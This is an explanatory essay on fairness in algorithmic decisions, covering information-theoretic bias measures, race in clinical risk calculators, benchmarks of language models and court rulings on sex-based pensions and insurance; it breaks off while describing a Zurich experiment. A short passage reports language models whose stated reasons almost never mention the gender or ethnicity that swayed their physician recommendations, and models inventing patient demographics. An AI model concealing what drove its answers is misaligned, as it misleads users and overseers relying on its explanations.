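Conditional statistical parity can also wrongly flag a decision as unfair. In another of their examples, an interview gives one group an extra point, while an exam measures ability without bias. A college that decides by the exam alone treats nobody differently because of their group. But among applicants with equal interview scores, those who got the extra point have lower exam results, so the college violates conditional statistical parity if the interview score is the legitimate feature. As with the biased grades, VoI-fairness avoids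 this mistake only if the essential feature is ability rather than the interview score.

### Exempt and non-exempt bias

Dutta and colleagues measure how much of a model's bias the legitimate features explain, rather than passing or failing the model. They divide its inputs into *critical* features, which an employer may weigh heavily even if they correlate with the sensitive attribute, and *general* features, which the employer may use only if they don't add bias. In hiring firefighters, the ability to lift weights might be critical and a reference letter general. Bias that the critical features explain is *exempt*, and the rest is *non-exempt*.

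The total is I(S; (Ŷ, U)), the *mutual information* between the attribute S and the pair (Ŷ, U), where Ŷ is the model's output and U is everything about a person that S does not influence. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The total is zero exactly when the model is counterfactually fair.

Including U exposes bias that would otherwise remain hidden. Suppose an advertiser shows expensive housing to White people with high incomes and Black people with low incomes. If half of each group has a high income, both groups see the advertisement equally often, so the output alone gives no information about race. But race can be determined from the output and income together, so the total bias is one bit.

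To find the non-exempt part, they use *unique information*, which is what one source reveals about a quantity and another source does not. Two sources can also hold the same information, or reveal something only in combination. The measure of non-exempt bias is

the smallest value of Uni((S, U₁) : (Ŷ, U₂) | critical features)

over all ways of splitting U into U₁ and U₂. The split matters when a critical feature already mixes the attribute with something else. Suppose that a coding test reflects both gender and skill, and a firm hires by test score and work experience. Anyone who knew an applicant's skill could work out gender from the test score, but that is no fault of the firm's model. Putting skill in U₁ and experience in U₂ gives a non-exempt bias of zero.

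The measure also detects bias that path labels miss. Suppose a critical feature equals gender for half of all people and the opposite for the rest. By itself, it reveals nothing about gender. A general feature records whose entry is reversed, and a model that combines the two recovers gender exactly. Since gender influences only the critical feature, a path-specific analysis exempts all of this bias. Dutta and colleagues count it as non-exempt because the critical feature does not reveal gender without the general feature.

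Both this approach and VoI-fairness test what the attribute adds beyond a list of legitimate features, but critical features must be inputs to the model, unlike essential features. The measure also evaluates a finished model, so it can rate a badly trained model as unfair even if the model's objective is fair. It requires causal knowledge because, as the researchers prove, no measure based only on the distribution of the observed data has all six properties they want. VoI-fairness does not require a causal graph, but the person applying it must know the objective.

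For a fixed model, declaring another feature critical never increases the non-exempt bias, but declaring another feature essential can make a fair objective unfair. For example, the objective of the college with biased grades becomes unfair if the grade is added to an empty list of essential features.

### The Pareto argument

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to constraints on policies in general. They consider a family of decision-makers who all want a college to produce graduates and who differ only in how much they value admitting members of an underrepresented group. Each has the utility function

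probability of graduating + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the group, 0 otherwise)

with some λ of zero or more. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if another policy with the same number of places is better for all of them. Their Theorem 1 says that, for almost every distribution of applicants, this is true of every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness. Counterfactual fairness is a special case. The theorem also covers a version of equalized odds that requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not.

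The reason is easiest to see for equalized odds. An undominated policy admits everyone above some probability of graduating, with one threshold for each group. The number of places and the requirement to admit future graduates at equal rates across groups determine both thresholds. Equalized odds also requires equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, and these thresholds would meet that requirement only by coincidence.

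*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* makes a related point about diabetes screening, where places are not limited. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, because the groups' risks differ. Thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans would bring both rates to 75%. But some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a test they need, and some White Americans at low risk would get one they don't need.

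The diabetes case is persuasive because the patients and the decision-maker want the same thing. Employers and applicants often want different things, so a loss to the employer does not show that anyone else is worse off. Similarly, the theorem covers people who care about graduates and diversity, but not someone who values equal error rates for their own sake. It also doesn't establish the size of the loss, which in the researchers' simulation ranges from modest to the complete loss of selection under a lottery.

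Jørgensen and colleagues use the argument to support their approach. Adding an offset to the utility of admitting one group, as they do for the mathematics department, gives a policy that is optimal for some decision-maker in the family, so no other policy dominates it. This holds only if the offset favours the underrepresented group. When both the test score and the résumé score are essential, the offset favours the majority, and the department ends up with fewer graduates and fewer minority students than under its original objective. VoI-fairness can therefore also lead to a dominated policy.

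### What it costs to block a path

Defenders of causal criteria can accept that fairness constraints increase a predictor's loss and ask how much each constraint adds. Plečko and Bareinboim define the *path-specific excess loss* as the increase in loss when a designer blocks one more causal path. Because this increase can depend on the order in which paths are blocked, they average it over all orders. They then divide the change in the gap between groups by the excess loss to show which paths, when blocked, reduce the gap most per unit of added loss.

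Their linear example illustrates how this differs from value of information. Let salary be group + qualification + noise, and qualification be group + noise, where group is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise in qualification has a variance of 1. The following figures are for linear predictors with a constant term, which the published example leaves out:

| Predictor | Gap between groups | Increase in squared error |
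|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2 | 0 |
| Group deleted from the inputs | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Direct path blocked | 1 | 0.25 |
| Direct and indirect paths blocked | 0 | 2 |
| Qualification relative to the group average | 0 | 1 |

The value of information is the 0.20 in the second row, which is how much performance the best linear predictor loses when it can't observe the group. Deleting the group reduces performance less than blocking the direct path because the predictor may then give qualification extra weight as a proxy. The predictor in the last row closes the gap with half the performance loss of blocking both paths, because it keeps the differences in qualification within each group. It still fails the path-specific criterion because it uses the group directly to cancel the indirect effect.

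Plečko and Bareinboim predicted salaries from 2018 US census data and examined the effect of gender. Blocking the indirect effect, which runs through education, family status and work, increased the loss most. Blocking the direct effect reduced the gap most for each unit of loss. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal point of view. They suggest that studies that found no tension often used equalized odds, which adds little loss when predictions are already good.

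This excess loss is relevant to whether a business can justify using a proxy, but, as with the rearrest data, any fault in the outcome affects the measurement. If employers underpaid women, part of the excess loss arises because the model no longer predicts that underpayment.

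## How much sensitive attributes add to real decisions

Researchers have measured the value of a sensitive attribute most carefully in medicine. Doctors often decide on a test or a drug by estimating a patient's risk of disease and comparing it with a threshold, and some of the calculators they use include race as an input. Medical organizations have begun to remove it. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a physician, welcomes new heart-disease guidelines that leave race out.

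The studies below measure how much value race adds by comparing the best decisions with and without it, given a calculator's other inputs. The objective is undisputed because its value depends only on whether the patient has the disease and gets the treatment. With disease as the essential feature, the objective is VoI-fair, and a VoI-fair policy may use race if race adds any value at all.

### The argument for using race

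Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, derive a formula for the gain. (The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2023.) Suppose a doctor who doesn't know race gives treatment A to everyone of a certain age. A doctor who does know it switches to treatment B for the groups that do better on B. The gain is

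share of patients who switch × their average gain from switching

In an earlier paper, *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, Manski (2021) concluded that leaving out race would harm patients of all races. The formula supports a weaker claim, because patients who would get the same treatment either way lose nothing, and they may include nearly everyone in a group.

Manski also answers the objections that race is a social category and that nobody has shown it to cause the disease, by comparing it to family history. Family history helps to predict breast cancer partly through shared genes and partly through shared surroundings, and doctors can use it without separating the two. The argument seems right as far as prediction goes.

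The argument assumes that doctors know the true risks, that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to patients, and that treating one patient does not affect another. Each assumption fails in some of the cases below.

### Diabetes screening

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) uses American health survey data on about 18,000 adults to compare a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index with one that also uses race and ethnicity. Its utility function subtracts 1 for each person screened and adds 70 for each case of diabetes detected. Screening someone with a risk of r is then worth 70r − 1, which is positive when r is above about 1.4%.

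The model without race was badly calibrated. Of the Asian Americans to whom it gave a risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Adding race corrected this, but the decisions improved much less than the predictions. The last column below divides each group's gain by the share of its decisions that changed:

| Group | Gain per person, in screening costs | Decisions changed | Average gain per changed decision |
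|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.077 | 16% | 0.48 |
| White | 0.016 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Hispanic | 0.0005 | 4% | 0.01 |
| Black | 0.0004 | 3% | 0.01 |

The average gain over the whole population was 0.015, or $1.50 per person if a screening costs $100. Black and Hispanic patients gained almost nothing, although the model without race underestimated their risk too.

As in the loan example, better predictions help only if they change a decision. An Asian American whose true risk is 5% gets screened even if their predicted risk is 2.5%. One whose true risk is 2% misses a screening if their predicted risk is 1%, but that screening was worth only 0.4 of its cost.

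Both effects shrink as the error shrinks. Suppose that near the threshold, a model underestimates a group's risk by e and a share f of the group falls within each unit of risk, and that the benefit of detection is b.

1. The model wrongly passes over people whose true risk is between the threshold and e above it. They make up a share f·e of the group.
2. Their risk is e/2 above the threshold on average, so each loses b·e/2.
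3. The group's loss per person is therefore b·f·e²/2.

Halving the calibration error cuts the value of race to a quarter.

### Heart disease and cancer

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for three diseases. It used the same national survey for heart disease and breast cancer. For lung cancer it used a trial with about 54,000 participants, reweighted because about 90% of them were White. For all three, the benefit of treating or screening someone who has the disease is now 1, and the burden of the intervention equals the risk threshold that doctors already use, so the intervention is worth the patient's risk minus the threshold.

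| Disease and decision | Threshold | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Gain from race, per 10,000 people | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: statins | 7.5% | 388 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Breast cancer: preventive drugs | 1.67% | 11 | 0.49 | 3% |
| Lung cancer: CT scan | 2.0% | 158 | 1.76 | 5% |

Race adds about 0.5% to the net benefit for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease. Dividing the gains by the number of changed decisions shows that the affected patients were, on average, about 1 percentage point from the threshold for heart disease and less than half a point from it for the cancers.

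The design could not have found a loss from using race, because Coots and colleagues treated existing calculators that use race as correct. They produced the race-free predictions by averaging the calculators' predictions over the races that a patient with the same other risk factors might have. They note that a new race-free model with better inputs might be better calibrated than these averages.

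In their diabetes paper, Coots and colleagues conclude that the gains may not justify using race if there are important reasons against it, such as a loss of trust in medicine. VoI-fairness does not weigh gains against such reasons. Its second condition depends only on whether an input has value, so half a unit per 10,000 people counts as much as 80 units.

### When treatment is scarce

The gains can be much larger when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. Coots and colleagues consider a case where only people with a heart-disease risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, can get statins. They estimate that using race would then raise the benefit to Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of 533. The patients whose treatment changes in this case have a risk near 12%, far above the 7.5% at which statins become worthwhile, so each change matters more.

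But scarcity also means that treating one patient can leave another without a place. If the number of places is fixed, using race might move a place from a patient with an 11% risk to one with a 13% risk. The higher-risk patient gains 0.055 and the lower-risk patient loses 0.035, for a net gain of 0.02. Most of the benefit to one group comes at the expense of another, so it is no longer true that patients of all races gain. Giving the place to the higher-risk patient may still be the right decision, but justifying it requires a judgment about who should have priority.

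### How other inputs change the value

Race can stop improving a prediction once better inputs are available. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a substance in the blood, and for years they adjusted the result by race. Manski and colleagues report that race does not improve the estimate once the formula uses another marker, cystatin. In the diabetes study, however, the model without race remained miscalibrated even after the researchers added ten more inputs, including waist size, income and family history.

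The kidney formula also shows that the effect of adjusting for race depends on the decision. The adjustment could raise a Black patient's estimated kidney function, which helped some patients qualify for the diabetes drug metformin but could also keep patients off the transplant list.

Sometimes race is useful because another input is less reliable for one group. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research by Anna Zink and others on family history, which medical records may capture less well for some races than for others. Race can then help a model interpret the record, just as knowing an applicant's group helped the college interpret biased grades.

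Removing features from a score can create a reason to use group membership where there was none. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove this for a decision-maker who ranks applicants by score. They assume that an applicant's true merit depends on features and not on group, but that the features behind high merit are rarer in a disadvantaged group. If the decision-maker drops some features and gives applicants who match on the rest the same average score, adding group membership makes the selection more accurate for at least some numbers of places, and lowers the disadvantaged group's share of those places.

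In a version of their two-feature example with convenient numbers, a college has 370 places and 1,000 applicants, half from an advantaged group and half from a disadvantaged group. An applicant is strong only with both good grades and a good essay. In the advantaged group, 90% have good grades and 80% have a good essay, independently of each other. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10% and 20%. That makes 360 strong applicants in the advantaged group and 10 in the disadvantaged group.

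| What the college uses | Strong applicants admitted | Admitted from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Grades and essay | 370 | 10 |
| Grades | 274 | 37 |
| Grades and group | 296 | 0 |

When a college sees both grades and the essay, knowing an applicant's group adds nothing. Without the essay, knowing the group lets the college admit 22 more strong students, because good grades go with a good essay 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. A college that used this information would reject everyone in the disadvantaged group, including the 10 strong applicants who can't prove themselves without the essay.

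Using grades alone admits more disadvantaged applicants than using both features, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that a more complex rule can always admit both stronger students and more disadvantaged ones than a simple rule. Here the college could admit the 10 strong disadvantaged applicants first and fill the other places at random from the remaining applicants with good grades. This would admit about one more strong student and two more disadvantaged students than using grades alone. The improvement is tiny in this case, and the college would have to read some essays.

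"Ban-the-box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

### Groups that lose from their own attribute

When treatment is not scarce, an optimal policy that uses group membership leaves no group worse off by the policy's own objective. Trained models do not have this guarantee. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two checks for a model that asks people for a group attribute:

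- Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a model without the attribute.
- No group should get better predictions by reporting a different group.

In one example, using age and sex reduced the overall error of a sleep apnoea screening model from 20.4% to 19.4%. But it raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

Adding sensitive attributes can make a model less accurate for one group, and a common cause is that the model makes one adjustment for sex and one for age but cannot represent how they combine. Suppose 25 young men and 25 old women all have a disease, and 24 young women and 27 old men do not. The best model without these attributes predicts that everyone is healthy, so it is wrong about the 50 people who are ill. The best model with separate adjustments predicts that everyone except the old men is ill.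 It is wrong about only 24 people, but they are the 24 young women, all of whom the first model classified correctly.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested models on six clinical datasets. With the usual method, logistic regression with separate adjustments, at least one group had a statistically significant loss of accuracy in at least four of the six. Training a separate model for each group removed this loss in only some datasets, because small groups provide little data to learn from.

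They also audited a model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Using race and sex raised the error rate by 2.7 percentage points for Black men and by 1.9 for men who were neither Black nor White. The error rate for this second group would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. The test data covered only about 400 patients in six groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study also measured prediction errors rather than utility, and the diabetes results show that the two can differ greatly. Still, the findings are a good reason to check how the model performs for each group before a clinic asks for the attribute. If a group does worse when the model uses the attribute, a simple remedy is to use the model without it for that group.

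### Value measured against the wrong outcome

All these measurements depend on which outcome the data records. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and others examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with complex medical needs, but the tool predicted future spending. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally ill White patients, which made the tool less likely to select them.

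As with rearrest, using race can then seem valuable while making decisions worse. Suppose that among patients with the same medical record, Black patients need 10 units of care on average and White patients need 8, but the system spends $500 per unit on Black patients and $1,000 on White patients. Expected spending is $5,000 for a Black patient and $8,000 for a White patient. A model without race ranks both groups equally. Adding race improves its predictions of spending but puts White patients first, although they need less care.

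Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this with a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer's team released. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending. The other used only the 128 inputs about current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. Because the smaller model also left out past spending, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from leaving out race.

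The condition given earlier for their arrest example covers linear predictions. More generally, an extra input cannot improve predictions of the true outcome if the predictions of the model that includes it have a zero or negative correlation with that outcome among people who are alike in all other inputs. If errors in the label are random and independent of the inputs, an extra input still helps or at worst has no effect.

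The better remedy is to predict the right outcome. In a guide that Manski quotes, Obermeyer and others accept that race may help an algorithm that predicts its ideal target, but they advise developers to focus on the target rather than the inputs. If measuring the true outcome for everyone is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a sample and using that sample to choose the inputs.

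Coots and colleagues warn that race may make predictions worse if groups differ in how often they are diagnosed with a disease rather than in how often they have it. This affects how far to trust the clinical gains above. The problem is probably smaller for the diabetes estimate, because the national survey includes laboratory tests. It is larger for hospital admissions, and Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better suited to auditing models of admissions than to making the predictions.

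### Whether language models use group membership only where it matters

Group membership is relevant to only some of the questions that language models answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell which ones. Their 16,000 multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as employment law, asylum and harmful stereotypes. For half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups. For example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

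They use two scores:

- *Difference awareness* is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model makes the right one.
- *Contextual awareness* is the number of right distinctions, divided by that number plus the number of distinctions the model makes where the groups should be treated alike.

A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on the first measure. A model that always distinguishes between them, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on the first measure but only 0.5 on the second.

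The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Of the 37 older tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a model could pass 32 by ignoring groups. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make more correct distinctions but also more mistaken ones.

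These models are now old, and the questions leave out medicine, but the concern that training against bias removes legitimate distinctions is still current. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains models to ignore race and gender and tests them on 1,819 questions of this kind. In 1,121 of them, the correct answer distinguishes between groups, so a model that always treated groups alike would get only 38% right.

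In medicine, audits usually change a patient's group and count how often the model's answer changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which adding demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions, and others in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions. Sex and age can matter to a diagnosis, so judging whether a changed answer is a mistake requires data on outcomes. One audit that used outcomes found that models gave patients harmful priorities because of homelessness, age or psychiatric history, but not because of race.

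Better accuracy alone doesn't establish that a sensitive attribute improves decisions. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), language models predicted disease better when given patients' demographic details. The researchers then gave one model only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender, without clinical evidence, to see what it inferred. They concluded that the gains might come from unstable generalisations about groups.

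Asking a model for its reasons is unlikely to reveal that it used a sensitive attribute. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) varied the details of physicians and recorded which ones models recommended. Gender and ethnicity accounted for 3.0% and 3.5% of the influence on the choice, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the 21,143 reasons the models gave. Most of the preferences favoured women and minorities. Hispanic women, for instance, had a 5.7-percentage-point advantage over White men.

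Models may even invent the attribute. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added one sentence about equity to medical questions that gave no demographic details. All 47 models tested sometimes invented a race, age or social situation for the patient, and in some cases this changed the recommended treatment or diagnosis. An invented attribute carries no information about the patient, so it has no value for the decision.

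## Legal and moral limits on using an informative attribute

Using an attribute may be legally or morally impermissible even if it raises expected utility. Courts have faced this issue most directly in disputes about sex and life expectancy. In two leading cases, one American and one European, judges barred a practice without disputing the statistics behind it.

### Pensions in the United States

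The American case is the Supreme Court's *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department paid the same monthly pension to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Women would draw it for longer on average, so the department made its 2,000 female employees contribute 14.84% more than comparable men. The women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

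Sex predicts longevity, but that was not a defence for using it. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that women as a class live longer than men. But Title VII protects individuals, and many women die earlier than the average man. Those women took home less pay and would get nothing in return. The department argued that it had charged for longevity rather than sex, but Stevens found no evidence that it had considered anything except sex. He also rejected its appeal to cost, because Title VII has no cost-justification defence. His test was whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for that person's sex.

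The ruling still allows an employer to consider the mix of men and women in its workforce when it estimates the total cost of a pension plan. An employer may also set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy annuities on the open market. Chief Justice Warren Burger, in a partial dissent that Leagle reproduces, found this second option anomalous because annuity sellers could use separate life expectancies for men and women.

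### Insurance in the European Union

EU law once made predictive value an explicit defence. Directive 2004/113 required equal insurance premiums and benefits for men and women, but it let member states permit proportionate differences if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats* that this exception would be invalid from 21 December 2012.

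The Council of the EU had argued that men and women are not in comparable situations if their risks differ. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the rule, which here was equal premiums. An exception with no time limit worked against that purpose. This reasoning is narrower than Stevens's because it starts from the aim of one directive. It does not prohibit every informative attribute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) note that insurers could still use age and disability.

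Under the guidelines, insurers may also use sex to calculate reserves or to price a whole portfolio, as long as no individual's premium depends on it. They may charge for a factor that correlates with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. They may also consider sex when they assess someone's health or family history, because of physiological differences between men and women.

An insurer that assesses health in this way is like the college that uses group membership to interpret a biased grade, while an insurer that charges by sex is like the firm that judges applicants by their group's average. EU insurance law therefore distinguishes between two uses that VoI-fairness treats the same way.

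The Commission treated workplace pensions separately because another directive, 2006/54, allowed different benefits for men and women where actuarial calculations justified them. On that reading, women's longer life expectancy could justify unequal benefits from a workplace pension but not from a private annuity.

### Parental leave

The European Union's Directive 2019/1158 requires member states to prohibit less favourable treatment of workers because they have applied for or taken parental leave. The prohibition has no exception for employers who can show that leave predicts lower output. Member states may let employers postpone leave for a reasonable period if it would disrupt the business, but disruption does not excuse unfavourable treatment.

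Jørgensen and colleagues cite this directive when they say the hiring firm's objective is arguably incompatible with EU law. But the directive applies to people who have an employment contract or relationship, and the prohibition covers leave they have already applied for or taken. The prohibition therefore fits a firm that denies someone promotion after they take leave better than a firm that rejects applicants who might take leave in future.

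Sex discrimination law is probably a better basis for their claim, especially if the firm uses gender to predict leave. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, and that the cost of her absence cannot justify it.

### When a job requires the attribute

Some jobs require a particular attribute. Title VII lets employers select by sex, religion or national origin where the attribute is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the business. It has no such exception for race. Directive 2006/54 has a similar exception for a genuine and determining occupational requirement, which must serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Casting an actress in a female role is a standard example.

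These exceptions come close to requiring that the sensitive attribute itself be essential, so they do not cover an attribute that merely predicts who can do the job. In Stevens's example, a job requires a certain height, and the employer may not refuse a tall woman because women are shorter on average. The firm that hires for heavy work and knows only each applicant's group does what Stevens says an employer may not do.

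### Inputs, objectives and audits

The legal risks differ depending on whether an organisation uses an attribute as an input to its decisions, to design or train the policy, or to check the results for bias.

Using the attribute as an input is the most open to challenge, even when it improves accuracy, because two people with otherwise identical records may get different decisions. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or setting different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that corrected a biased test as the college corrects its grades would violate this rule, even if the corrected scores measured ability perfectly. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. If the groups in the simulated mathematics department were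 racial, its offset would be hard to defend after that decision.

The position is less clear when the attribute appears only in the objective. The hospital's simpler repair subtracts 15S from the utility of a hire, and Jørgensen and colleagues describe the resulting term in the policy as a "penalty/bonus given on the basis of S". Consider two applicants with qualifications of 0 and an interviewers' liking of 0.5, one from each group:

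| Objective and inputs | Expected utility, group +1 | Expected utility, group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 7.5 (hire) | 7.5 (hire) |
| Repaired objective, group observed | −7.5 (reject) | 22.5 (hire) |
| Repaired objective, group not observed | 0.6 (hire) | 0.6 (hire) |

In the second row, the applicant from group +1 would have got the job but for their group. In the third row, the hospital uses group membership only to calculate the utility of past hires, then trains a policy on qualifications and liking alone, so applicants with identical records get identical decisions. A court might still object that the hospital designed its objective by reference to the group. The policy also still applies the correction by inferring group membership from the other inputs.

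Auditing is the easiest use to defend, because it does not itself involve decisions about anyone. In the EU, the main obstacle is data protection law, which restricts the processing of "special categories" of data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and parental status are not among them. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

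The EU has since widened the exception. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes a proposal to replace the approach of Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Negotiators then restored the strict-necessity requirement, as Digital Watch reported in *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Article 4a also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment does not oblige them to look for bias. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December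 2027.

Article 4a suits an audit or a single correction during training. It is a poor fit for a policy that needs every new applicant's ethnicity, because the organisation can't stop collecting the data and delete it while the policy runs. Article 4a also only permits data processing, so the resulting decisions must still comply with equal-treatment law.

### A VoI-fair policy that the Supreme Court rejected

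The pension case shows how much VoI-fairness can differ from legality. Suppose the department wanted each contribution to match the cost of that employee's pension as closely as possible, measured by squared error, and regarded lifespan as the essential feature. An employee's lifespan would determine the cost, so also knowing their sex would add nothing, and the objective would be VoI-fair.

The department cannot observe lifespans, so sex helps it predict costs. The VoI-fair policy therefore charges women more, the practice the U.S. Supreme Court held unlawful.

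The department could reach the lawful result by denying that lifespan is essential. With no essential features, its objective is unfair, and the repair is to remove the difference between men's and women's average costs. A good argument for this choice is that a pension exists partly to protect people from the expense of a long life, so it makes little sense to charge them for the prospect of one. Stevens similarly observed that in group insurance the better risks always subsidise the poorer ones. The framework can therefore reproduce the Court's result, but only if someone has already decided that men should share the cost.

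### Whether accurate generalisations wrong people

Stevens thought that fairness to individuals mattered more than fairness to classes. Taken literally, a right to be treated as an individual would rule out nearly every prediction, because even a credit score judges a person by how similar people behaved. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed a weaker reading, in which treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, which can include statistics about groups.

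On this reading, an employer acts wrongly if it could test applicants' strength but judges them by sex instead, while a pension fund that uses sex to predict lifespan may not. Burger drew the same distinction. He wrote that a woman can refute a generalisation about strength, but nobody can disprove a prediction about an employee's lifespan until long after the fund has had to set its contributions. Justice Harry Blackmun, who concurred in the judgment but joined only part of the opinion, also stressed that nobody can know in advance when a particular employee will die. Value of information supports this distinction, since sex loses its informational value once the employer has measured strength, and no comparable measurement exists for lifespan.

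Stevens made another argument that this reply doesn't refute. People easily read separate mortality tables as evidence of innate differences, although men's heavier smoking may explain a significant part of the gap. A fund that charges by sex reinforces that belief and charges a female smoker more than a male nonsmoker. Recording who smokes would be more informative about each person and would probably reduce the value of knowing their sex.

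A further objection is that the difference may result from earlier injustice, which the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues we have a duty not to compound. In the lending study by Coots and colleagues, for example, adding race made predictions of default more accurate but would have lowered approval rates for Black borrowers. If past discrimination left those borrowers with lower savings or less secure jobs, denying them loans based on the more accurate predictions would harm them again.

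Income and credit history can reflect the same injustice, so the argument does not explain why a lender may use them but not race. The argument seems more useful as a consideration in choosing essential features. A lender that names repayment as essential has in effect decided that the reasons people default don't matter.

Defenders of using accurate group statistics reply that ignoring information also harms people, including members of disadvantaged groups. Diabetes screening is their strongest example, because nobody gains when a model that ignores race misses Asian Americans who would benefit from a test.

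Pensions are different, because equal contributions mainly move money from one group to another. If all 12,000 employees in the Los Angeles case had earned the same salary, and the fund had needed the same total, equal contributions would have raised each man's payment by about 2.5% and lowered each woman's by about 10.8%. No money is lost as long as employees cannot leave the scheme. The welfare argument is therefore much weaker for decisions that divide a fixed cost among people.

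A ban does not always help the group it appears to protect. Because women live longer, pricing by sex gives them smaller annuities but cheaper life insurance. The rule in *Test-Achats* removes both differences, so a woman gains when she buys an annuity and loses when she buys life insurance.

### Intuition as the final test

Jørgensen and colleagues call human intuition "the ultimate arbiter" of whether a definition of fairness is appropriate. They consider a policy intuitively fair if it seems morally appropriate to them within the simplified world of the example.

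Their use of intuition weakens one argument for the approach. They support VoI-fairness by saying they know of no intuitively fair policy that it disallows. But they also let their intuitions about the resulting policy influence which features they treat as essential, as when they replaced graduation with the test score for the mathematics department. Some of the agreement between the approach and their intuitions therefore results from how they chose the features. The agreement would be better evidence if they had fixed the essential features before working out the policies.

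People also disagree about these limits. Eight justices took part in the pension case, and two thought the higher contributions lawful. Blackmun agreed that the department should lose, but wrote that he might have seen nothing discriminatory in recognising that women live longer. All eight had the same facts, and much of their disagreement was about whether longevity could count as a ground separate from sex.

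### An experiment on choosing a fairness metric

Kandul and colleagues tested whether guidance about utility changes people's views. In March 2024, they brought 109 participants to a laboratory in Zurich, with an average age of 23 and backgrounds in science and technology. The participants imagined an American employment agency that uses a model to predict who would find work after job coaching, and offers coaching to those people. They saw how many of the model's predictions were right and wrong for Black and white job seekers, and rated the fairness of the decisions from 1 to 7. They then chose one of four metrics for comparing the groups, calculated the gap by that metric, and rated the same decisions again.

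The 54 people in the control group chose directly from the four metrics. The other 55 answered two questions that led to one of the same metrics:

1. Who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who get it and find a job, or everyone about whom the model is right?
2. Should the comparison include all job seekers, or only those who would find a job after coaching? The instructions mentioned the cost of coaching people who stay unemployed as a possible reason for the narrower comparison.

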